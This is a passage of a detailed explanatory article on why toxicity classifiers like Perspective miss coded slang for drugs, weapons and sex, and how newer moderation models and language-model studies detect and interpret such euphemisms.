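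Innocent-looking words, open slang and crude synonyms each need a separate average. The researchers should also publish the full list of swaps and score every attribute, since a swap that barely changes toxicity might change another score much more. Threat scores moved the most in the rescored prompts, by an average of about 0.19 compared with about 0.10 for toxicity. A test of weapon words that reported only toxicity could miss a change in threat scores, and for sexual words the sexually explicit attribute matters most.

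Finally, the results should include the share of sentences that cross a threshold, counted in both directions, with a confidence interval. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 sentences drop from above 0.5 to below it. If the sentences were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2 to 4 per cent. But sentences that share a swap tend to behave alike. With *m* sentences for each swap and a correlation of *r* between them, 1,000 sentences are worth only

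1,000 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If there were nine swaps, one for each of the weapon keywords, *m* would be about 111. A modest correlation of 0.1 would then reduce the 1,000 sentences to the equivalent of 83, and the interval would widen to between 1 and 9 per cent. Spreading the same 1,000 sentences over 50 swaps would make them worth about 345, so a repeat would gain more from testing extra words than from collecting extra sentences.

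## Why does a toxicity classifier miss coded language about drugs, weapons and sex?

A toxicity classifier misses coded talk about drugs and weapons mainly because its makers asked raters to judge how rude comments were, and a coded offer to sell something is usually polite. The score is also lower because the training comments contain little of the slang that buyers and sellers use, the classifier relies heavily on single words that often appear in rude comments, and many coded words have a much more common innocent meaning.

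Toxicity classifiers mainly detect rudeness, so sentences about drugs and weapons score low even in plain language. Replacing the plain word with a euphemism lowers the score slightly further, because slang is scarce in the training data, the classifier relies on single words, and euphemisms have double meanings. Even a classifier that correctly interpreted every euphemism would score a coded drug sentence only as high as the plain one.

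### The raters were judging manners

Civil Comments is the best public record of what Jigsaw wanted raters to look for. It contains about two million comments that readers posted on roughly 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, using a commenting plug-in of the same name. When the plug-in closed, its makers released the comments, and Jigsaw had raters label them. The raters had to decide whether each comment met Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, according to Jigsaw slides published by the data conference series Data Council.

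The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists seven main labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. The value of each label is the fraction of raters who applied it. About a quarter of the comments also have 24 labels for the kinds of people they mention, such as "Buddhist" or "transgender". None of these 31 labels covers drugs, weapons or illegal sales.

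An honest rater who saw the comment "I have heroin for sale, please message me if you're interested" would probably have called it not toxic and left the other six main labels blank. A classifier that gives this comment a low score has therefore learned what the raters taught it. A site that bans drug sales may reasonably call the low score a miss, but the mistake is using this classifier to detect drug sales.

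Some raters might still have marked such a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its published instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. A polite advertisement for heroin could drive people out of a discussion about schools. This may partly explain why plain drug sentences score well above zero, though the swearing and arguing in real posts probably matter more.

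Labels also depend heavily on how researchers put the question. In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021) wanted raters to find both veiled and open insults. With an early version of the instructions, raters missed the insult in "Peter is an idiot" 43 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 5 per cent after the researchers added two warm-up questions, one about openly toxic words and one about communities that a hidden insult might target. Raters who need prompting to notice an open insult are unlikely to have labelled drug offers consistently without being asked about them.

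### The training comments contain little trade slang

People who comment on news articles often mention drugs and guns, but they are usually discussing laws, crimes or overdoses and have little reason to advertise. Wikipedia discussion pages, another early source of training comments for Perspective, are about how to write an encyclopedia. The training data therefore probably contains little trade slang, but this is an inference, because the published descriptions don't count slang words. Nario and colleagues, who also used Civil Comments, warn against applying their results to other types of forum, where the content may be very different.

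Even a collection of this size can contain very few examples of one coded word. The main training portion of Civil Comments has 1,804,874 comments. If one comment in 100,000 contains a particular word, and one use in 20 is coded, the expected number of coded uses is

1,804,874 / 100,000 × 1/20 ≈ 0.9.

The frequencies are invented, but a classifier would learn almost nothing from a single example, especially if the rater who read it didn't recognise the slang.

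Jigsaw later used much broader data. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was first pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of this text came from web documents and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages, including comments that sites had sent to Perspective. The model was then trained on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity.

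Pretraining should help the model recognise well-known slang such as "weed" without anyone labelling it. But the labels in the second stage of training still concern toxicity, so the model would recognise more slang without becoming any more likely to flag a drug sale.

A team that builds a classifier specifically for drugs has a different problem. Posts about drugs are rare, so researchers often search for them with a list of keywords, and ambiguous words make poor search terms. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* describes how researchers building X-Sensitive, a labelled collection of 8,000 tweets, checked their keywords by hand and removed "snow", which can mean cocaine but usually doesn't in tweets.

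Leaving "snow" out of the keyword search makes sense when labeling takes a lot of work. Suppose that one "snow" tweet in 200 is about cocaine. To find 50 examples, annotators would have to read 10,000 tweets, which is more than the whole collection, and the researchers wanted at least three people to read each one. But without that keyword, the training data will contain "snow" only in tweets that matched another keyword. The test tweets come from the same search, so a classifier could score well on them and still miss other tweets that use "snow" to mean cocaine.

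Keyword searches do find some slang. "Weed" and "mushroom" are among the five most distinctive terms in X-Sensitive's drug tweets, along with "drug". A search can find slang that people use mainly for drugs, but it misses a word like "snow" because the everyday meaning is so common.

### Single words have a large effect on the score

A simple classifier gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word is commoner in toxic comments and negative if it is commoner in harmless ones. The classifier adds the weights of the words in a comment to a starting value, then turns the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

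score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

One standard way to set a word's weight is to divide the share of toxic comments that contain it by the share of harmless comments that contain it, and take the natural logarithm. Suppose a classifier trained on 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless comments scores the sentence "My cousin can get you some ___". The starting value and the weights of the words around the blank add up to −1.5.

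| Word in the gap | Toxic comments with the word | Harmless comments with the word | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marijuana | 24 | 20 | ln(24/20) ≈ 0.18 | 0.21 |
| pot | 20 | 20 | ln(20/20) = 0 | 0.18 |

These invented counts give scores very close to the real averages for drugs, 0.209 and 0.178. A drug's name needs to be only slightly more common in rude comments than in polite ones to produce a gap of this size, and nothing in the calculation represents drugs or selling. For comparison, a word found in 95 toxic comments and five harmless ones would have a weight of 2.94 and raise the same sentence's score to 0.81.

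Perspective uses a neural network, so a word's effect on the score depends partly on the words around it, but tests suggest that single words still have a very large effect. The clearest evidence is in *Critical Perspectives* (Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, 2022), a peer-reviewed paper that compares Perspective's scores with human ratings of 250 short texts. The researchers wrote 25 texts for each of ten categories, including blackmail, stereotyping and sexual harassment. The table shows average scores for three of the categories, on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1.

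| Category | Human rating | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts meant to trigger a false alarm | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Neutral texts | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Eighteen of the harmless texts contained swearwords, and Perspective scored them all above 0.5. Even "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 0.67. The sexual harassment examples were offensive without being crude. One told a woman that she looked good in her dress and would probably look even better without it. Perspective scored this remark 0.23, while the human rating was 0.85.

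Rosenblatt and colleagues designed the texts to expose Perspective's weaknesses, so the averages overstate how often it fails. In each category, they wrote 15 texts while checking Perspective's scores, and kept toxic ones only if they scored below 0.5. They then wrote ten more without checking. The same three researchers also rated the texts, having agreed to assume that the writer of each one meant harm.

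The swearword result is harder to dismiss. At most 15 of the harmless texts went through the checking stage, so at least three of the 18 with swearwords did not, and these also scored above 0.5. Rosenblatt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which adding one swearword to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82. The open classifier Detoxify also scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote.

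Harmless words, such as those for groups of people, can acquire a high weight. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. "Gay" often appears in abusive comments, so a model that has seen too few friendly uses may treat the word as a sign of toxicity. The effect varies with the training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a harmless comment that ended "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French.

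Jigsaw tried to correct this by adding training examples that used identity words in harmless sentences. According to the slides from Data Council, the bias had been worse in short comments, and the correction reduced it there but did not remove it. Short comments have few other words to offset a misleading one. The same should apply to euphemisms, so swapping one word in a six-word offer will probably change the score more than the same swap in a long post.

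A classifier can miss a euphemism because it learns from the comments in which a word has often appeared. "Pot" can lower the score of a sentence about drugs because it has often appeared in comments about cooking. The same mechanism can raise the score of a friendly sentence that contains "gay", since that word has often appeared in abuse.

### One word, two meanings

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and give similar vectors to words that appear in similar sentences. Older methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector. Zhu and colleagues explain that this works for slang with a single meaning, such as "ammo", but poorly for a word like "ice", because its vector mostly reflects sentences about frozen water rather than methamphetamine.

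A simplified example shows the size of the problem. Let (1, 0) stand for frozen water and (0, 1) for methamphetamine, and suppose that 95 per cent of the uses of "ice" are about frozen water. If the fixed vector were a plain average of all the uses, it would be

0.95 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 1) = (0.95, 0.05).

The usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The blended vector has a similarity of 0.999 with the frozen water meaning and 0.05 with the drug meaning. The more common meaning also dominates in real methods, although they don't calculate a plain average. A classifier that uses such vectors starts with the same numbers for "ice" in a drug advertisement as in a recipe.

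Context-sensitive models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, adjust each word's vector to fit the sentence. When "ice" appears near "vendors" and "pure", its vector can move towards the vectors for other drugs, and when it appears near "coke" and "glass", it can stay close to other things people put in drinks. This keeps the two meanings from blending if the model was trained on enough examples of both and the rest of the sentence contains a clue.

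Many sentences contain no clue to what a coded word means. Zhu and colleagues give the example "Why is it so hard to find ___?", where the missing word was "heroin" but could have been almost anything. If the word were "ice", a reader would need to know where the question was posted. A drug forum would suggest methamphetamine, while a thread about a heatwave would suggest frozen water.

Perspective scores a text without any information about the writer, the forum or the earlier conversation. The people who rated Civil Comments also couldn't see the comment that each one was answering. In a later project, raters saw the earlier comment too, but only for 9,969 comments. A rater who sees "I can get you some ice" on its own has no good reason to suspect a drug sale, so a classifier trained on that rater's answer won't learn to flag it.

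When the context is clear, a context-sensitive model might correctly associate "ice" with methamphetamine, but it has learned from its training labels that a polite sentence about methamphetamine is not toxic. Recognising the drug would raise the toxicity score only if the model were trained on different labels.

### What Jigsaw's newer model improved

Jigsaw's model, which Lees and colleagues describe, is context-sensitive and processes text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. Most language models first cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so changing one letter can split a familiar word into pieces that rarely appeared together in training. Jigsaw's model has no fixed vocabulary. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to those scores. It learns the scoring during training, so it can adapt to unusual spellings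 and emoji.

Lees and colleagues measured most of their results by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.4 and 0.2, and two harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.1 to every score wouldn't change it.

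The researchers tested altered spellings by replacing up to half of the letters in Civil Comments with characters that people could still read. On the original text, Jigsaw's model did about as well as the older Perspective and two other models. It outperformed them at every level of alteration, although its results also got worse as more letters changed. After extra training (fine-tuning) on comments with 30 per cent of the letters altered, its AUC returned to its original 0.86.

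The model also did well on emoji-based hate, again after fine-tuning. On a set of 3,930 short statements, many of which used emoji hatefully, its larger version classified 90.8 per cent correctly, compared with 87.9 per cent for the best earlier result.

Progress was much smaller on covert toxicity, which is offensive content that is not obvious from the words. Even after fine-tuning for this task, the larger version reached an AUC of only 0.607, meaning it would rank a covertly toxic comment above one that isn't about 61% of the time. mT5, a general-purpose language model, did equally well, so reading bytes seems not to have helped here. This is probably because coded words are normally spelled correctly. For example, "pot" consists of the same three bytes whether it means a cooking pot or marijuana.

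Nario and colleagues made the covert test deliberately hard by building it from comments that Perspective had given low scores and that no more than 40 per cent of the original raters had called toxic. The same model had an AUC of 0.977 on an ordinary sample of English comments. TensorFlow's catalogue has also carried a warning since June 2022 about a possible quality problem in the covert data.

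The test is also about comments that mention a group of people, not about drugs or weapons. Its categories include sarcasm, hidden threats and subtle discrimination. Coded words share a category with altered spellings, and there is no separate result for them. The test therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that a model that handles disguised spelling well can still do badly when the meaning is disguised.

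Better training labels help somewhat. Nario and colleagues fine-tuned one version of BERT on ordinary toxicity labels and another on both ordinary and covert toxicity labels. For comments that most raters considered covertly toxic, the average score was 0.21 from the first version and 0.44 from the second. But the AUC rose only from 0.52 to 0.59, so many harmless comments must have received higher scores too. The increase in the average score therefore overstates the improvement.

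The extra labels helped more on a second collection, which focused on subtle discrimination. The AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The share of covertly offensive comments that scored above 0.5 rose from 4 to 18 per cent, so a site using that threshold would still have missed more than four-fifths of them.

Jigsaw launched the new model on 9 December 2021 for Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. English initially stayed on an older model, although users could request scores from the new one through an experimental attribute. The older model therefore almost certainly scored the English sentences that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2021. Rosenblatt and colleagues assumed they were testing the new model, but their English scores may also have come from the older one.

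### Why sexual language behaves differently

The focus on rudeness affects sexual language much less, because many plain sexual words are also swearwords or insults. In X-Sensitive, tweets that annotators marked as sexually explicit were often also marked as profane. The five most distinctive terms in those tweets were nearly all crude, while none of the five for drugs was a swearword. A plain sexual word can therefore have a high weight in a toxicity classifier, and that weight is lost when an innocent-looking word replaces it. Raters also had a label for sexual content, so they had a reason to notice it.

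Weapons show the opposite pattern, with an average drop of only 0.003, possibly because people on news sites argue about guns in both polite and abusive comments. The word "gun" may therefore be a weak sign of rudeness. If the classifier gives it a weight close to zero, replacing it with a euphemism would barely change the score. This is a guess, since nobody outside Jigsaw can inspect the weights.

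Part of the larger drop for sexual terms comes from the formula that turns weights into scores. A change in *z* moves a score near 0.5 much further than a score near 0 or 1. To see the effect without this distortion, we can convert the average scores back with

*z* = ln(score / (1 − score)).

On this scale, the drop is about 0.20 for drugs, 0.02 for weapons and 0.37 for sexual terms, so the sexual drop is less than twice the drug drop rather than three times as large. If the sexual sentences had dropped by only 0.20 on this scale, like the drug sentences, their average score would have fallen by 0.048, from 0.612 to about 0.564. So roughly half of the actual drop of 0.090 would have happened even if the classifier gave plain sexual words no more weight than drug names. These figures are rough because converting an average score is not the same as averaging the converted scores.

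Sexual remarks without crude words score about as low as plain drug sentences. Rosenblatt and colleagues considered their harassment examples highly toxic, yet these averaged 0.219, compared with 0.209 for the drug sentences. The researchers chose many of the harassment examples for their low scores, so typical remarks of this kind may score higher.

Perspective had an attribute, "flirtation", that was closer to this kind of language. According to the documentation for the *perspective package*, it covers pickup lines, compliments on appearance and subtle sexual innuendo, while "sexually explicit" covers references to sexual acts, body parts and other lewd content. Jigsaw classed flirtation as experimental, and a site that used only the toxicity score would not have seen the flirtation score.

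## Do moderation models with drug, weapon and sexual categories recognise coded language?

A suitable category gives a model grounds to flag a polite offer of drugs, which a toxicity classifier lacks, but the model must still recognise "ice" as methamphetamine. Recent large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often do this when the rest of the post contains a clue. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found that four such models identified most of the tweets in which "smack" meant heroin. When the researchers replaced opioid slang with words that nobody uses for drugs, the models still recognised 59 per cent of the opioid tweets on average.

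### Which tools cover drugs, weapons and sex?

The table compares three current tools with Perspective. The entries for those three are based on their published definitions, and a model may flag more or less than its definitions cover.

| Tool | Offer to sell drugs | Offer to sell a gun | Sexual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | No attribute | No attribute | "Sexually explicit" |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Not clearly covered | Partly, under "illicit/violent" | "Sexual" |
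| Llama Guard 4 | "Non-violent crimes" | Probably "non-violent crimes" | "Sexual content" and "sex crimes" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the site's policy covers | Whatever the site's policy covers | Whatever the site's policy covers |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores text in 13 categories, none of them specifically about drugs. The nearest is "illicit", which OpenAI defines as content that gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". The sentence "I have heroin for sale" doesn't instruct anyone, so it seems to fall outside the definition. The "illicit/violent" category covers weapons slightly more directly, because it also includes references to violence or to procuring a weapon.

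The "sexual" category is broader. It covers content meant to arouse and content that promotes sexual services, so it should include a coded advertisement for prostitution if the model recognises the code. It excludes sex education, so sex educators have less reason to avoid the word "sex" under this definition than under a ban list.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the underlying model's area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which is roughly its precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of test texts in the category. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit content and 0.725 for illicit/violent content. Part of the difference could come from illicit texts being rarer in the test data. OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model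 in September 2024, and the figures do not separate coded wording from plain wording.

Llama Guard 4, from Meta, labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories it violates. Drugs come under "non-violent crimes", for which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives "creating or trafficking narcotics" and producing unlicensed firearms as examples. A separate category called "indiscriminate weapons" covers weapons of mass destruction, so an offer to sell a pistol would not belong there.

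Meta wrote these definitions for chatbots. They forbid an AI model to create content that enables, encourages or excuses a crime, so applying them to a person's forum post requires a loose reading. A site can rewrite the category descriptions to suit its own rules, but it would then need to test the result, since Meta's published accuracy figures apply to Meta's own definitions.

Those figures are modest. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, reports that the model caught 69 per cent of unsafe English chatbot responses and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones, averaged over 13 categories. Suppose the same rates held on a forum where 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule. The model would flag 69 of them along with

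0.11 × 9,900 = 1,089

harmless posts, so only about 6 per cent of the flagged posts would break a rule. Moderators would have to read about 17 posts to find each violation.

### Can a site write its own category?

Some newer models have no fixed categories. A site supplies a written policy with each post, and the model classifies the post as violating the policy or not. OpenAI released two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and short borderline examples. One stated aim of such a policy is to catch "subtle, coded or indirect violations".

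This suits coded language better than a fixed list of categories. A site could forbid drug sales, explain in the definitions that "ice" can mean methamphetamine, and add one example about a dealer and another about a cold drink. When the slang changes, the site can edit the policy without retraining the model. But the guide covers how to write a policy and has no figures for how many coded posts the models catch.

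OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) does include tests of how accurately the models apply policies in general. In one test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2 per cent for a model OpenAI uses internally. These figures understate how often the models apply a single policy correctly. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that got each policy right 86 per cent of the time would get all five right only about 47 per cent of the time.

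The models also performed well on an older set of texts that OpenAI labelled for moderation, with an F1 score of 82.9. This set covers sexual content, hate, violence and harassment, so the score is little evidence of how well the models detect drug or gun sales.

Cost limits how far a site can use these models. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on every post, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's own practice is to run small, fast classifiers first and send only the relevant posts to the slower model. If the first classifier doesn't recognise a coded post, the slower model never receives it. Suppose that the first stage passes on 60 per cent of coded drug posts and the second recognises 90 per cent of those. Together they catch

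0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54,

or 54 per cent. A toxicity classifier would make a poor first stage, since even plain drug sentences scored only 0.209 on average in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

A smaller model that applies written policies could reduce the need for a first stage. *CoPE* (2025) describes one that reached an F1 score of 91 on hate speech, compared with 87 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. It scored only 73 on harassment, so performance on one type of harm is a poor guide to performance on another. The comparison omits Llama Guard for harms outside its categories, a limit that a model accepting any written policy doesn't have.

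### How well did earlier models recognise the topics?

*Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) presents X-Sensitive, a collection of 8,000 tweets that allows a comparison between general language models and ready-made moderation tools. The tweets are labelled for six kinds of content, including drugs and sexually explicit material but not weapons. The drugs label covers tweets that encourage, promote or glorify the use of regulated drugs, or mention buying, selling or trying to obtain them, but not tweets that merely talk about drugs. Only 3.9 per cent of the tweets received this label.

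At least three people annotated each tweet, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each kind of content. The tweet received a label if at least one person answered "yes" and nobody answered "no". The researchers chose this rule to include more borderline content, and it does let one "yes" outweigh two "not sure" answers. But if two annotators recognise a slang word for a drug and the third takes it literally and answers "no", the tweet doesn't get the drugs label. The rule could therefore remove some of the coded posts that would be most useful for testing a classifier.

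The table shows F1 scores for drugs and sexual content. "Fine-tuned" means that the researchers trained the model further on X-Sensitive tweets.

| Model or tool | Drugs | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | No score | 81.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No score | 73.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | No score | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 53.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 64.9 | 84.0 |
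| GPT-4o, with examples | 61.1 | 81.7 |

None of the three ready-made tools has a drugs score. Perspective had no usable attribute, and the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's endpoint from before it had the "illicit" categories. Llama Guard 2 had a category for non-violent crimes, but they didn't match it with their drugs label, so the gap in the table partly reflects how they paired the categories.

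On sexual content, Perspective did better than the other two tools and came within five points of the best model. A classifier built to detect rudeness can evidently recognise sexual language if it has a suitable attribute and the language is plain enough.

The drug scores are much less certain, because 3.9 per cent of the roughly 2,000 test tweets is only about 78. If a model found 65 per cent of 78 drug tweets, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 54 to 76 per cent. GPT-4o's 11-point lead over the fine-tuned model could therefore be partly luck. But GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage, because its instructions listed "drugs" as a category without explaining that merely talking about drugs was allowed. The fine-tuned model could learn this from the training tweets.

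These scores measure whether a model recognises a kind of content, whatever words the writer used. Nobody labelled which tweets used coded language, and the keyword search left out "snow", so a model could get a high score while missing every truly ambiguous word.

X-Sensitive is still in use, and *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes it as particularly useful for testing explicit wording without clear harmful intent. Coded language is the reverse case because the wording looks innocent but the intent may break a rule.

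The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o has had several successors. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable material. It reports recall consistently above 90 per cent for Google's Gemini models. One of the three categories was drugs, alcohol and tobacco, but recognising a bottle or a cigarette requires no knowledge of slang.

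### Tests on real drug slang

Song and colleagues tested slang recognition more directly by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, their annotated sentences from drug forums and asking whether particular words referred to drugs. Without the explicit drug names on the researchers' list, the model had to rely on slang, less common names and context.

GPT-4o-mini found most of the drug words but raised many false alarms. In the Reddit sentences, it found about 354 of the 447 drug words and wrongly marked about 468 others, judging by its recall of 79 per cent and precision of 43 per cent. JEDIS, a system that the researchers built for this task, found about 277 with only 139 false alarms. The F1 scores were 56 for GPT-4o-mini and 64 for JEDIS. Results were similar for sentences from the forum of Silk Road, a dark-web drug market that closed in 2013.

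Song and colleagues concluded that detecting drug jargon requires a specially designed system, and that giving a general model detailed instructions is not enough. Carpenter and colleagues' test of four larger models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) weakens that conclusion. Each model reasoned about a tweet in writing, then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the tweet referred to opioids.

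"Smack", which usually means to hit something, was the harder of the two words they tested on all four models. They took all 5,895 tweets containing it from a random 1 per cent sample of Twitter in September 2022. One researcher labelled them by hand and judged that 28 were about opioids and 102 were unclear. The table shows how many of these each model flagged.

| Model | Opioid tweets flagged (of 28) | Unclear tweets flagged | Unrelated tweets flagged | F1 score |
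|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 7 | 1 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 25 | 20 | 54 |

A ban list containing "smack" would have flagged all 5,895 tweets, though only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of those 28, and its five false positives were all tweets that the researcher couldn't classify. The models did even better on a slang word for fentanyl that is also the name of a make-up brand, with GPT-4 reaching an F1 score of 97.

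Gemini found the most opioid tweets but had by far the most false alarms. It might suit a site whose moderators check every flag, since reading 72 tweets to find 27 about opioids takes little work. A site that deletes flagged posts automatically would do better with GPT-5, which had fewer false alarms.

In a second task, the researchers gave the models tweets they had not selected by searching for slang. Of 4,062 labelled tweets, 114 were about opioids. The models found between 69 and 97 per cent of these, while six published lists of drug terms matched between 5 and 39 per cent. The models' figures are probably too high, because the researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related or unsure, but only a sample of those it had marked as unrelated. The labelled set therefore underrepresents opioid tweets that GPT-4 missed, and other models may miss many of the same ones.

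The labellers' own knowledge of slang also limits the measurement. A second researcher independently labelled 2,000 tweets and agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All four models flagged one tweet that the first researcher had marked as unrelated. It named a pharmaceutical company that once made a codeine cough syrup, and the researchers later decided that the models were probably right.

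### What happens when the slang is new?

A model might recognise "smack" only because its training data contained many explanations of the word. Carpenter and colleagues therefore took 160 tweets containing ambiguous slang, half of them about opioids, and replaced the slang with Pokémon names. No model could have learned these names as words for opioids, so a model had to infer the subject from the rest of the tweet.

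With the original slang, each model classified at least 90 per cent of the 160 tweets correctly, so it found at least 64 of the 80 opioid tweets. With the invented slang, the models found about 47 on average. Precision stayed at 98 per cent on average, so they raised very few false alarms.

This is close to a substitution test for large language models, except that it replaces known slang with unknown slang rather than plain words with slang. It suggests that these models usually detect well-known euphemisms but miss a substantial share of posts that use a new one. The result also depends on the tweets. The researchers used opioid tweets that a person could recognise, so most probably contained some clue besides the slang. A sentence such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?" would give a model no such clue.

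Flagging only some uses of a new drug term may be enough for a model to help researchers discover it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that researchers could notice an unfamiliar term in flagged tweets, then search for it elsewhere. Finding the term this way is easier than knowing exactly which drug it stands for.

The test is also limited as evidence about moderation because "related to opioids" is much broader than "against the rules". A politician's tweet about the dangers of fentanyl counted as a correct detection, and a site that removed every opioid-related tweet would remove public health warnings along with dealers' posts. Carpenter and colleagues developed the method to monitor the overdose crisis across whole populations, and they strongly oppose using it for automated censorship or to profile individuals.

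The second limit is that all the words were for opioids. Success with "smack" doesn't show that the same models would recognise "heater" as a gun, or that they would understand sexual slang or young people's slang. Sexual slang often depends on tone or on what two people have already said to each other, and young people's slang can change before a model's next training run. All four models now have successors, which probably handle drug slang at least as well.

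### The trade-off between hiding and being understood

A writer can always choose a more obscure code, but readers will find it harder to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off. They altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, each at five levels of intensity, to produce 700 versions. They then asked seven language models whether each version was misinformation and, in a separate test, what the altered words had originally been.

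One of the seven kinds of alteration was the code word. GPT-4o-mini failed to detect half of the statements when they contained an average of about 2.7 code words each. (An appendix gives 3.7, but the lower figure fits better with the paper's finding that 80 per cent of statements escaped detection with four code words.) Understanding failed with far fewer code words. With just one, the model recovered the original wording in only 40 per cent of cases.

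Fillies and colleagues express the writer's problem as a formula. Let *U* be the share of readers who understand the message and *D* the probability that the software detects it. The writer wants to maximise

*U* × (1 − *D*),

which is the share of the audience that a message can be expected to reach without detection. With one code word, *U* was 0.40 and the fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini puts *D* at about 0.93, so the product is only about 0.03. With three code words, most statements escaped detection, but the fitted curve for understanding is practically zero. In this experiment, a coded statement therefore almost never both escaped detection and remained understandable.

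Newer models did not detect more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, each reached the halfway point at about 1.7 code words. Claude's good results on opioid slang came from a very different task. Here, the models had to decide whether a statement was false, using only the statement and general knowledge of COVID-19. If a code word replaces the subject of a false medical claim, the literal sentence may no longer be a medical claim. A model that then answers "not misinformation" has missed the hidden meaning but judged the literal words correctly. A drug post doesn't have to be false to break a rule, so a model can flag it after recognising only the general subject.

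GPT-4o-mini was better at detecting altered spelling than coded meaning, and still detected more than 80 per cent of statements at the highest level of one type of respelling. Jigsaw's 2022 model was also much better at detecting altered spelling.

The experiment's numbers may not apply to drugs, weapons or sex, for several reasons. The readers were language models, not people. The understanding test required a close match with the original words, although a reader can often get the point of a message without recovering every word. The researchers also wrote the statements and alterations, and used only statements that GPT-4o had already recognised as misinformation.

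The most important difference is that nobody had used these code words before. Fillies and colleagues emphasise that understanding depends on common ground, the knowledge that writers and readers share. Millions of people know that "pot" can mean marijuana, but language models have learned that meaning from the same public conversations. A small group can agree on a private code that no model has been trained on. Avoiding detection is hardest for someone who wants to reach strangers, such as a dealer looking for new customers, because a code that strangers can understand has probably appeared in the text models learn from.

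## Can software discover coded words and work out what they mean?

Software can find coded words that nobody has listed for it, but many of its suggestions are wrong, and it is worse at working out what the words mean. When Zhu and colleagues tested their own system on posts from drug forums, five of its first ten suggestions were on a published list of drug euphemisms. Its first guess at which drug a euphemism stood for was right 20 per cent of the time.

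Euphemism detection is finding which words in a collection of posts stand in for a topic, such as drugs. Euphemism identification is working out which target keyword a known euphemism stands for. A moderator could use detection to learn that "pot" is suspicious, then identification to learn that it probably means marijuana. Both methods analyse a whole collection of posts to produce information about words, and don't determine whether a particular post breaks a rule.

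### Comparing two collections of text

One way to find a coded word is to look for a word that appears near different words on different sites. *Reading Thieves’ Cant* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes Cantreader, a system built on this idea. For example, "popcorn" tends to appear near "eat" or "chocolate" on ordinary sites, but on the drug market Silk Road, where it could mean marijuana, it appeared near words such as "buds".

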